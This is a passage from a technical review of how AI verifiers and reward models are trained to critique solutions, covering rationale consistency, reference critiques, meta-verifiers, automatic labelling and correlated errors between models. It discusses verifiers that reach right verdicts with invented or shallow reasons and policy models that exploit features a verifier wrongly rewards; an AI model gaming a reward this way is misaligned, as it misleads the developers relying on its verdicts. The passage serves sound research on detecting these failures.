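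Each model listed five reasons in order of importance before choosing. A second model then compared the list with the human points and scored each match from 0 to 1, giving nothing for a reason too general to locate the problem. Each reason could match only one human point, so a model could not collect credit for several points with one broad remark. The score, called rationale consistency, is

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / Hₖ

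where N is the number of comparisons, Hₖ is the number of human points in comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total that any one-to-one matching gives.

In one comparison, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer. They noted that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" and matched none of the experts' four points. The larger o3 checked the length, noticed the missing name and matched three of the points.

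Among the 19 models in the study, o3 and o3-mini chose about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. The score counts only how many of the human experts' points a model recovers and gives no credit for a valid reason that no expert mentioned, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of a model's reasons were wrong. The score is more useful for comparing models, and their ranking changed little when different people annotated a set of creative writing (a rank correlation of 0.85).

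Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right choice made for a wrong reason "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Their experiments do not test for this behaviour, and a model can produce the pattern they describe simply by learning shortcuts.

They then trained one verifier with GRPO using a reward for its verdict alone, and another with that reward multiplied by the average precision of its reasons. Average precision is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come early in the list. Suppose the experts made four points and the verifier's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the first and second reasons matched instead, it would be 0.5. A wrong verdict reduces the whole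 reward to zero. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the verifier started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

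Both versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, but the version trained on verdicts alone stopped much of its checking, and most of its reasons praised one answer without mentioning the other. Some of the improvement to 0.37 probably comes from learning what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention, because the training reasons came from the same dataset. On creative writing, with different annotators, the score rose by only about 0.01.

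The difference also affected a policy model trained with each verifier. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, it scored 69.1 with the verifier trained on reasons and 62.0 with the one trained on verdicts alone. On the hard prompts it scored 21.2 and 19.1 respectively, but the confidence intervals overlap.

This method needs human reasons for every training example, and PRM800K has none. Later methods try to manage with fewer.

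### Reference explanations from a stronger model

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write most of the reference explanations. For datasets with only a preference label, Gemini was told which answer people preferred and asked to explain why. For HelpSteer3, it combined three experts' reviews into one explanation. During training, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether the verifier's critique identified the decisive points in the reference. The verifier received a reward of 1 only if its verdict was right and its critique passed this check. The method therefore needs human labels for all the data but human reasons for only part of it.

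The main measure is spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose reasoning does not match the reference. For the 14-billion-parameter verifier, it was 40.0% on HelpSteer3 before training. Rewarding verdicts alone raised it to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. For the 8-billion-parameter verifier, rewarding verdicts alone lowered it from 45.8% to 44.6%, and R-Align lowered it to 34.6%, so training on verdicts alone does not always make the reasoning worse.

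Spurious correctness may also help explain why verifiers with similar accuracy can have very different effects in training. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B, the larger verifier described in *Reward Reasoning Model*, scored 74.7% and an untrained Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, but their rates of spurious correctness were 59.0% and 40.0% respectively. Lai and colleagues used each verifier to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy model trained with RRM-32B got much worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

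The differences were smaller with verifiers the researchers had trained themselves. The policy model averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the 14-billion-parameter verifier that had learned from verdicts alone, and 61.7 after training with the R-Align version. Across all the verifiers compared, the policy model's final score correlated at 0.37 with the verifier's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.95 with the share of cases the verifier got right for the right reason. The 0.95 correlation is based on only a handful of verifiers, and the run with RRM-32B may account for much of it.

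The references are the method's weak point. Gemini 3 Pro is given the label before it writes, so it will produce a justification even if it can't work out why the label is correct. If a developer told it that a subtle step in a proof was wrong, it could invent a fault, and training would then penalise critiques that named the real one. Gemini 3 Pro also did most of the grading. Human reviewers of 53 cases largely agreed with its grades (an F1 of 0.90), but they checked only whether critiques matched the references, not whether the references were correct.

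### Making a few human critiques go further

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people and 48,000 had only a label. From the written critiques, they trained a model to produce a checklist of the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second model marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are misstated, the score for the reasoning is

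q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three points correct, one missing and one misstated, q = 6/9 = 0.67. If the critique had left out the misstated point, q would be 6/8 = 0.75, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. The verifier's reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, where the constant λ sets the weight of the reasoning.

The checklist also helps when every critique in a group has the wrong verdict. Under GRPO, the verifier normally learns nothing from such a group. EnGRICH gives the verifier the checklist and the marks for one of its failed critiques, without the label, and has it revise that critique. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed critique and the group becomes useful for training.

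The 12-billion-parameter verifier gave unreliable critiques with 17.1% of its right verdicts. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for reasoning but kept the revisions, that share rose to 25.8% and average accuracy over seven tests fell from 70.3 to 68.2. Ordinary GRPO scored 67.4, so most of the verifier's lead over it depended on the reasoning reward.

The checklist model had to keep learning during training. It was rewarded more when critiques with right verdicts scored higher on its checklists than critiques with wrong ones, so it could learn from the 48,000 pairs that had no human critiques. When Li and colleagues stopped this training, the verifier averaged 66.7, lower than with ordinary GRPO. Rewarding a critique for covering the points on a poor checklist can evidently be worse than not rewarding its reasoning at all.

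To use EnGRICH on solution steps, a developer would need people to explain at least some of the errors they mark. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 3,000 human critiques were enough to help, and adding more helped further. That is far fewer than the 800,000 labels in PRM800K, although explaining an error takes longer than marking it. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs, instead uses a model called a meta-verifier to check whether the faults named in a critique are real.

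### Whether unsound critiques still teach accurate verdicts

A developer who only needs verdicts may not mind bad reasons. Experiments on question answering give this view some support. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), small models fine-tuned on correct answers with incorrect reasoning still answered well. *Position* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which models trained on incorrect reasoning outperformed those trained on correct reasoning. However, incorrect reasoning lowered accuracy in another test in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*.

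The studies of verifiers allow a closer test because they compare training on verdicts alone with training on verdicts and reasons. The table shows only the verdicts' accuracy. JudgeBench consists of hard questions about knowledge and reasoning, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style.

| Verifier | Test | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
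|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Average of three tests | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Average of three tests | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 4B | Average of seven tests | 65.9 | 69.2 |
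| Li and colleagues, 12B | Average of seven tests | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The reply is partly right, because verifiers trained on verdicts alone are still fairly accurate. But every verifier did better when its reasons also counted in training, and the largest gains were on JudgeBench, where superficial cues probably help least. The size of the gain is uncertain. When Li and colleagues ran Wang, Liu and colleagues' method themselves, it did no better than GRPO on verdicts, although it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques while GRPO used all 60,000.

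The closest evidence for step-by-step mathematics comes from Tang and colleagues. They gave a model a correct reference solution and had it critique other solutions and correct them. In some critiques, the model approved every intermediate step and then called the last one wrong, apparently because the final answer differed from the reference. Such a critique gives the right verdict on the solution but does not locate the actual mistake. To remove bad critiques, Tang and colleagues kept only those whose corrected solution passed a further check by the same model. This left 92% of critiques on GSM8K problems and 27% on olympiad problems.

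Skipping this check lowered the trained model's F1 for finding errors from 40.2 to 37.2, with 10,000 training critiques in each case. The test gives credit only when the model also corrects the solution, so part of the drop may come from worse corrections rather than worse verdicts.

Unsound critiques should do the most harm to a verifier's ability to accept correct steps. A verifier that has learned to invent faults can invent one in a correct step and answer "No", whereas one that has learned to describe real faults will find few there. The reply is therefore most convincing for a verifier that only ranks answers similar to its training data. It is much weaker for a verifier that has to approve correct work, or for one used to train a policy model, because the policy model can learn to exploit superficial features that the verifier rewards.

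All three studies in the table use reinforcement learning on preferences between whole answers, so applying their results to DPO on step labels, as in R-PRM, is an inference. DPO might give similar results because it also selects critiques by a two-way verdict. But a critique of a step may be less likely to match the label by luck, because a flawed step often has one definite fault, whereas people can prefer an answer for many reasons. With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the verifier also writes no new critiques during training, so it has less opportunity to discover new shortcuts than with reinforcement learning.

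If unsound critiques turn out to be common in step data, a developer could use them for DPO. Each would be paired with a critique that reaches the same verdict by identifying the real fault, and the verifier would be trained to prefer the sound critique. Because the verdicts are identical, the verifier would learn only from the difference in reasoning. None of the three studies tried this.

### Auditing a sample by hand

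A developer can find out how serious the problem is by reading a few hundred critiques that passed the filter. Using a model for this first check is risky. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and found that, without a human critique for comparison, GPT-5-mini judged only 49% of them correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. Given the main points of a human critique, the models reached 86% and 92% respectively.

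The following procedure combines the checks that several research groups have used.

1. Divide the surviving critiques into four groups, by verdict and by whether the step was easy or hard. The share of the teacher's attempts that matched the label is a reasonable measure of difficulty. Draw 100 critiques at random from each group.
2. Give two reviewers the problem, a reference solution and the steps up to the one in question. Before they open the critique, have them write one sentence saying what is wrong with the step, or that nothing is. Otherwise a fluent critique may persuade them that its fault is real.
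3. For each "No", have them check whether the named fault exists and whether it is the one that makes the step wrong. *ScalePRM* has a useful category for critiques with a correct label but an incorrect or incomplete explanation.
4. Have the reviewers repair only the fault that the critique names. If the step is still wrong, the critique missed the real problem. When a critique includes its own correction, they should check that it follows from the named fault, since *RealCritic* (2025) warns of critiques that point out an error and then avoid it by solving the problem another way.
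5. For each "Yes", have them redo the calculations in the critique and check that it examined the claim the step depends on. A critique that only restates the step and approves it is unsound even though its verdict is right.
6. Let the reviewers read about 30 critiques together to agree on categories, then classify the rest separately and settle their disagreements. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), researchers used this approach on 601 wrong solutions. They derived six types of error from the first 30, and these covered 93.5% of the solutions.
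7. Calculate the unsound share in each group and weight it by the group's size in the full dataset. In the example at the start of this section, the filter kept 250 critiques of easy flawed steps and 100 of hard ones. Equal samples would show 20% and 50% unsound, which average 35%, but the correct overall figure is (250 × 20% + 100 × 50%) / 350 = 29%.

With 100 critiques in a group, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the hard "No" cases need different treatment, such as a stronger teacher or a reference solution. The developer can also use the reviewed critiques to test an automatic checker. If the checker cannot tell sound critiques from unsound ones in this sample, the developer should not use it to filter the rest.

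## Labelling new data without human annotators

R-PRM used PRM800K's human labels in every round of preference optimisation, but a fixed set of labels yields fewer useful pairs as the verifier improves. Developers can easily generate new and harder solutions, but these have no labels. They can infer labels from repeated checks by models, or produce solutions whose labels are known in advance.

### Training a verifier and a meta-verifier

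Proofs are particularly hard to label because they often have no final answer to compare, which also rules out Monte Carlo rollouts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with human labels and gradually stopped using them. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

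The group trained a verifier on these scores with GRPO. The verifier writes a critique that lists any faults in the proof and ends with a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the reward is

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. This reward has the weakness described in the previous section, since a verifier can invent a fault and still get the full reward if it gives the right score.

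To correct this, experts also scored the first verifier's critiques, and the group trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. Its instructions tell it to give 0 if none of the faults named in a critique are real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the critique gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults. The verifier's reward then becomes

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

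The table shows how this changes the reward for three critiques of a proof that experts scored 0.5.

| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no fault, gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old reward was higher for inventing a fault than for overlooking one, and the new reward reverses this. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so it gives the last critique full marks, and only R_score penalises a missed error.

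On held-out proofs, the average meta-verifier score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. In the preference experiments in the previous section, by contrast, rewarding good reasons usually made the verdicts more accurate too. The same meta-verifier had also supplied the training reward, so the rise in its score may be partly an artefact, and expert grades would have been a better test.

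### The automatic labelling rule

Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find in a single critique. At first, the group had the verifier write several critiques of each proof to help the experts. They noticed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from less data. They therefore handed that task to the model as well, using this rule:

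1. The verifier writes n critiques of the proof.
2. Each critique that reports a fault, with a score of 0 or 0.5, gets m meta-checks. The critique is upheld if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault is upheld in any critique, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the group discards the proof or sends it to experts.

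Suppose that n is 8 and k is 2, and that four critiques score the proof 1, two score it 0.5 and two score it 0. If the meta-checks uphold both zeros, the proof is labelled 0, although the other six critiques scored it higher. If they uphold only one zero, the proof gets no automatic label, even if they also uphold both scores of 0.5. If they uphold none of the four critiques that scored it below 1, the proof is labelled 1.

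This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The paper says that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but it does not give the agreement rate, the number of proofs the experts checked, the values of n, m and k, or the share of proofs discarded. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how often the rule passed a flawed proof or rejected a correct one.

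The final model's competition results are indirect evidence that its checks work. It searched for proofs of 24 problems from three 2024 and 2025 competitions, stopping early on a problem if a proof passed all 64 critiques. Experts judged 20 of the problems fully solved, and all 20 proofs had passed every critique. On the others, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. However, 24 problems are too few to estimate a small error rate.

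### How often a fault escapes

If each critique independently catches a fault with probability d, all n critiques miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. When d is 20%, the fault is missed by all of eight critiques 17% of the time, all of 16 critiques 2.8% of the time, and all of 64 critiques about 6 times in 10 million.

Requiring k upheld critiques makes the rule more cautious. With eight critiques, k = 2 and meta-checks that uphold every real fault, the same flawed proof has a 50% chance of a correct label. There is a 34% chance that only one critique finds the fault, which leaves the proof with no automatic label, and a 17% chance that the proof is wrongly labelled correct.

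More critiques also mean more false alarms, so the rule needs meta-checks. Suppose the verifier invents a fault in 10% of its critiques of a correct proof. The chance that 64 critiques contain no invented fault is 0.1%, so a rule without meta-checks would reject nearly every correct proof. If each meta-check wrongly confirms an invented fault 20% of the time, a majority of five meta-checks does so 5.8% of the time. When k is 2 and all the invented faults lead to the same score, about 69% of correct proofs get full marks, 26% get no automatic label and 5% are wrongly labelled flawed.

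All these calculations assume independent errors. If the model can never detect a fault, d is 0 and it goes undetected however many critiques the model writes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 new proofs are flawed, and 50 of those contain only faults the verifier cannot detect. Even if 64 critiques catch all the other flawed proofs and pass every correct one, the rule labels 550 proofs correct, and 50 of them (9%) are flawed. The next verifier would learn from these 50 proofs to accept the faults that the current one misses.

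Most faults probably lie between these extremes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by letting α, the chance that a check accepts a flawed answer, vary between answers. The share of flawed answers that pass n checks is then the average of αⁿ. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong in one of Han's examples. Half of the original answers are correct, all of the correct ones pass, and a single check accepts 30% of the flawed ones. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same flawed answer.

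| Checks passed | Wrong, if checks are independent | Wrong, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After ten checks, the true error rate is about 3,000 times the rate expected if the checks were independent. Later checks help less because the flawed answers that remain are the ones most likely to fool the verifier. The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, but a developer can estimate the actual value by collecting two verdicts on each of a set of answers known to be wrong. Han stresses that these answers must be the policy model's own errors, and recommends checking with a different family of models or an outside tool rather than adding more checks by the same model.

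Even different models can miss the same errors. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models label every step of 200 proofs. Each model made at least one mistake on roughly 20% to 28% of the proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong on fewer than one of the 200, but they were all wrong on 26. That count may overstate how often the models share mistakes. Some of the 26 depend on the benchmark's conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof stops short of its conclusion, and an error in the benchmark's labels would also look like a mistake by all four models. Three of the four were also versions of Claude, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

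### Agreement with people in later work

Several later studies measured how well automatic labels agree with human ones. In *ScalePRM*, the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. A single check by a model agreed with them on 76% of steps, and a majority vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%. A verifier trained on the majority labels had an average F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on labels from a judge that knew the right answer. The researchers think knowing the answer misled the judge, which tended to approve bad steps that led to the right answer and reject good steps that led to a wrong one.

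In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three models to label proofs. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. They kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. They then divided the proofs into batches by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote them, and had people check at least 30 proofs per batch. The labels in a batch had to agree with the human checks at least 75% of the time in the first round of checking, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.

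All five verdicts agreed on every proof, but 12 of the 30 batches failed, so unanimous models can evidently be wrong quite often on particular kinds of proof. Agreement averaged 94.3% in the 18 batches that passed, which is probably a slight overestimate because the group selected those batches for high agreement. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to label the whole dataset by hand.

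Reinforcement learning on this data raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. Yang and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning a model on the judges' critiques first, but this made its reasoning worse, probably because the model copied superficial features of their style.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, still relied on experts, who scored about 2,000 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and explained the errors. A meta-verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, compared critiques with the experts' explanations to produce the reward for training the verifier. The meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

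That figure is weak evidence about DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has no expert explanation to consult. When GPT-OSS-120B judged proofs without such an explanation, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. The comparison is inexact because checking a specific fault, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, is easier than searching a whole proof for faults.

Strict filters also discard correct work. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had a model solve problems, then trained it on only the solutions that passed all of its own checks. In their best setting for mathematics, the model wrote eight solutions per problem and judged each one 15 times. If a correct solution has a 95% chance of passing each judgement, and the judgements are independent, it has only a 46% chance of passing all 15. With few solutions per problem, the strictest filters sometimes left too little to train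 on. But in coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. A developer who labels proofs by repeated checks faces the same trade-off, although this experiment trained a model to solve problems rather than to verify solutions.

### Making solutions whose labels are known

More checks by the same model cannot add knowledge it lacks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that rewards a model generates for itself are limited by what it already knows unless something external is added. One way to add outside information is to control how each solution is made, so that its label does not depend on a judge.

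An early example is *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model to judge answers to general requests without human preference labels. A model answers a request, then writes a similar but different request and answers that too. The second answer should be a worse response to the original request, even if it is well written, so the better answer is known in advance. The model compares the two answers several times and trains on the judgements that pick the better one. Repeating this process raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench from 75.4 to 88.3. The labels could be wrong if the two requests are so similar that the second answer is no worse than the first.

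Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, used planted mistakes to train a verifier for agents that do household tasks in a simulator. Their datasets contained successful attempts but almost no failures, so they asked OpenAI's o3 to write a realistic failed version of each successful attempt, in which the agent might fetch the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or skip a necessary step. In one example, the agent should look for a tennis racket, but in the failed version it tries to pick up the racket before finding it. They also had o3 critique every action in both versions, and they trained a 3-billion-parameter verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

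At each step, the agent proposes 16 actions, and the verifier writes five critiques of each and chooses the action with the most approvals. This raised the average success rate from 65% to 71% on one set of tasks and from 44% to 49% on another. The same base model without verifier training gave no improvement on either set, so the gains came from training on the planted mistakes and critiques. A much smaller teacher worked nearly as well, reaching 69% on the first set. However, the teacher both invented the mistakes and labelled the actions, so if it misunderstood the task, that could affect both.

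Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labelled the errors a model made naturally instead of planting errors. The model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It tried to prove the theorem without seeing Lean's responses, so the mistakes were its own. If Lean rejected a step, they labelled that step and all later ones wrong. A second model then tried to separate mathematical errors from errors that were only in the Lean code. This produced about 152,000 step labels for 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

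The labels for correct proofs appear to be much more reliable than those for flawed ones. In a blind check of 99 proofs, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The group then removed the categories in which Lean had mostly rejected sound mathematics, but in each of the two largest remaining categories, the judge still considered 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. A computer check guarantees that the formal step is wrong as written, but the corresponding step in ordinary language may still be right.

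Despite this noise, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels reached a balanced accuracy of 72.8% on Hard2Verify, an outside test of difficult proofs. The same model scored 63.1% when trained for the same length of time on PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test a judge's labels on the same proofs, so some of the advantage may come from training on proofs instead of short solutions.

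### Planted and natural errors

A verifier that catches planted errors may do much worse on natural ones. *PRMBench*, described in the opening section, consists mostly of planted errors, so a high score there does not guarantee that a verifier will find the mistakes a policy model makes on its own.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with natural ones in answers based on database queries. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers and measured how often their system withheld the answer. For the kinds that a model had to judge, it withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced naturally. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers used as controls, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold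 a natural error than a correct answer.

Planted errors can be easier to find because the teacher changes a specific part of sound work, which may leave a visible contradiction. Omissions are harder to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers, and every system struggled with omissions. Seven errors went undetected by every system. Natural proofs often have similar gaps. Of the 97 flawed proofs in Yang and colleagues' test set, 56.7% had incomplete reasoning. A teacher that mainly plants false statements would therefore leave out a very common type of error.

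Making planted errors resemble natural ones may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on planted mistakes failed to teach them to correct their own arithmetic, even though the planted mistakes included nearly all of those the models made naturally. A verifier has the easier task of judging work it is given, so planted errors may be more useful for training one, as they were for household agents.

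It is safest to use planted errors to add types of mistake that the training data lacks, and to test the verifier on natural errors that experts have labelled. A developer who labels proofs automatically should also have experts read a random sample of those that got full marks, because those proofs will contain the errors that every check missed. If the experts read 100 and find no faults, up to about 3% of all the proofs with full marks could still be flawed, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to read about 300 and find no faults.

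## How a verifier's errors reinforce themselves

A verifier that helps label its own training data can pass its mistakes on to its next version. It may have inherited these mistakes from the teacher whose critiques it was trained on, or it may share them with the teacher and the policy model because all three were trained on similar data. A small error may also grow during training, either because the verifier's verdicts become its next labels or because a policy model learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

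### One mistaken rule over two rounds

The false identity in the cosine problem, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), is an easy mistake because the same formula is true for sine. Suppose a verifier accepts it in 60% of its critiques, and a developer has 1,000 incorrect solution steps that rely on it. The verifier writes five critiques of each step.

If people have already labelled the steps, the verifier's opinion doesn't affect the labels. Suppose they made a mistake on 5% of the steps, so 50 wrong steps have the label "correct". Without human labels, the developer might use the majority verdict of the five critiques. If the critiques are independent, the chance that at least three accept the step is

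0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 68.3%,

so 683 wrong steps get the label "correct". Suppose also that each round of training moves the verifier's acceptance rate halfway towards the share of labels that say "correct".

| Source of labels | Wrong labels, round 1 | Acceptance after round 1 | Wrong labels, round 2 | Acceptance after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 32.5% | 50 | 18.8% |
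| Verifier's majority verdict | 683 | 64.1% | 751 | 69.6% |

The human labels contain the same 50 mistakes in both rounds, however bad the verifier is, whereas the verifier's own labels get worse as the verifier does. With human labels, all five critiques wrongly accept the step in about 8% of the correctly labelled cases, so the filter discards all five. The verifier learns nothing from those steps, but they don't strengthen the error.

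The same procedure improves a verifier wherever most of its critiques are right. Suppose the false identity appears in a tenth of the training steps, and the verifier judges the other steps correctly 80% of the time. After two rounds of training on its own majority verdicts, its accuracy on the other steps rises to about 93%, while its accuracy on the false identity falls from 40% to 30%. Its overall accuracy rises from 76% to 86%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that self-labelling had worked.

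Fixed human labels protect only against errors that occur in the labelled solutions. If no solution in PRM800K used the false identity, the labels could not correct a verifier that accepts it. The labels also cover only the verdict, so a critique that correctly rejects a step but invents the reason can still pass.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 requests, then fine-tuned separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests of general requests.

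Let Wᵢⱼ be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let Aᵢ be the average of Wᵢᵢ and Wᵢⱼ. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

½ [ (Wᵢᵢ − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (Wⱼⱼ − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ ].

If each student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other judge, the score is 20%. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students.

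The score measures only the difference between two judges, so it would be near zero if both rewarded the same superficial features. The result for GPT-4o and Llama therefore doesn't show that those judges were impartial. Every large score involved Gemini, so some of the effect may be specific to that model.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. All these results are for Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

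| Relationship between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same requests | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, new requests | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for another student. The judge's preference for such models therefore persisted through two generations of training, even when the second generation used different requests.

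Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The training method also made a large difference. The score was only 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of answers for DPO instead of writing the answers for fine-tuning. By analogy, a verifier is probably most likely to pick up its teacher's habits from the seed critiques, which it learns to reproduce word for word. If the policy model also learned from that teacher's solutions, the verifier might overrate a familiar style. But the study didn't test step verifiers. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage,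 so the problem is probably more serious for open-ended requests than for checking calculations.

### Errors that separate models share

A teacher from another company can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing results from two public leaderboards to examine how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

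| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

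They then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A verifier that works this way could hold back a policy model that has surpassed it.

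For verdicts of "Yes" or "No", two verifiers that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same case. A standard measure is error consistency,

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. The expected share for independent errors is e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Two verifiers with 80% accuracy have e = 0.68 and should both be wrong on 4% of cases. If they are both wrong on 10%, c is 0.80 and κ is 0.375. A developer who keeps only the labels on which they agree would then keep two and a half times as many wrong labels as independence would predict.

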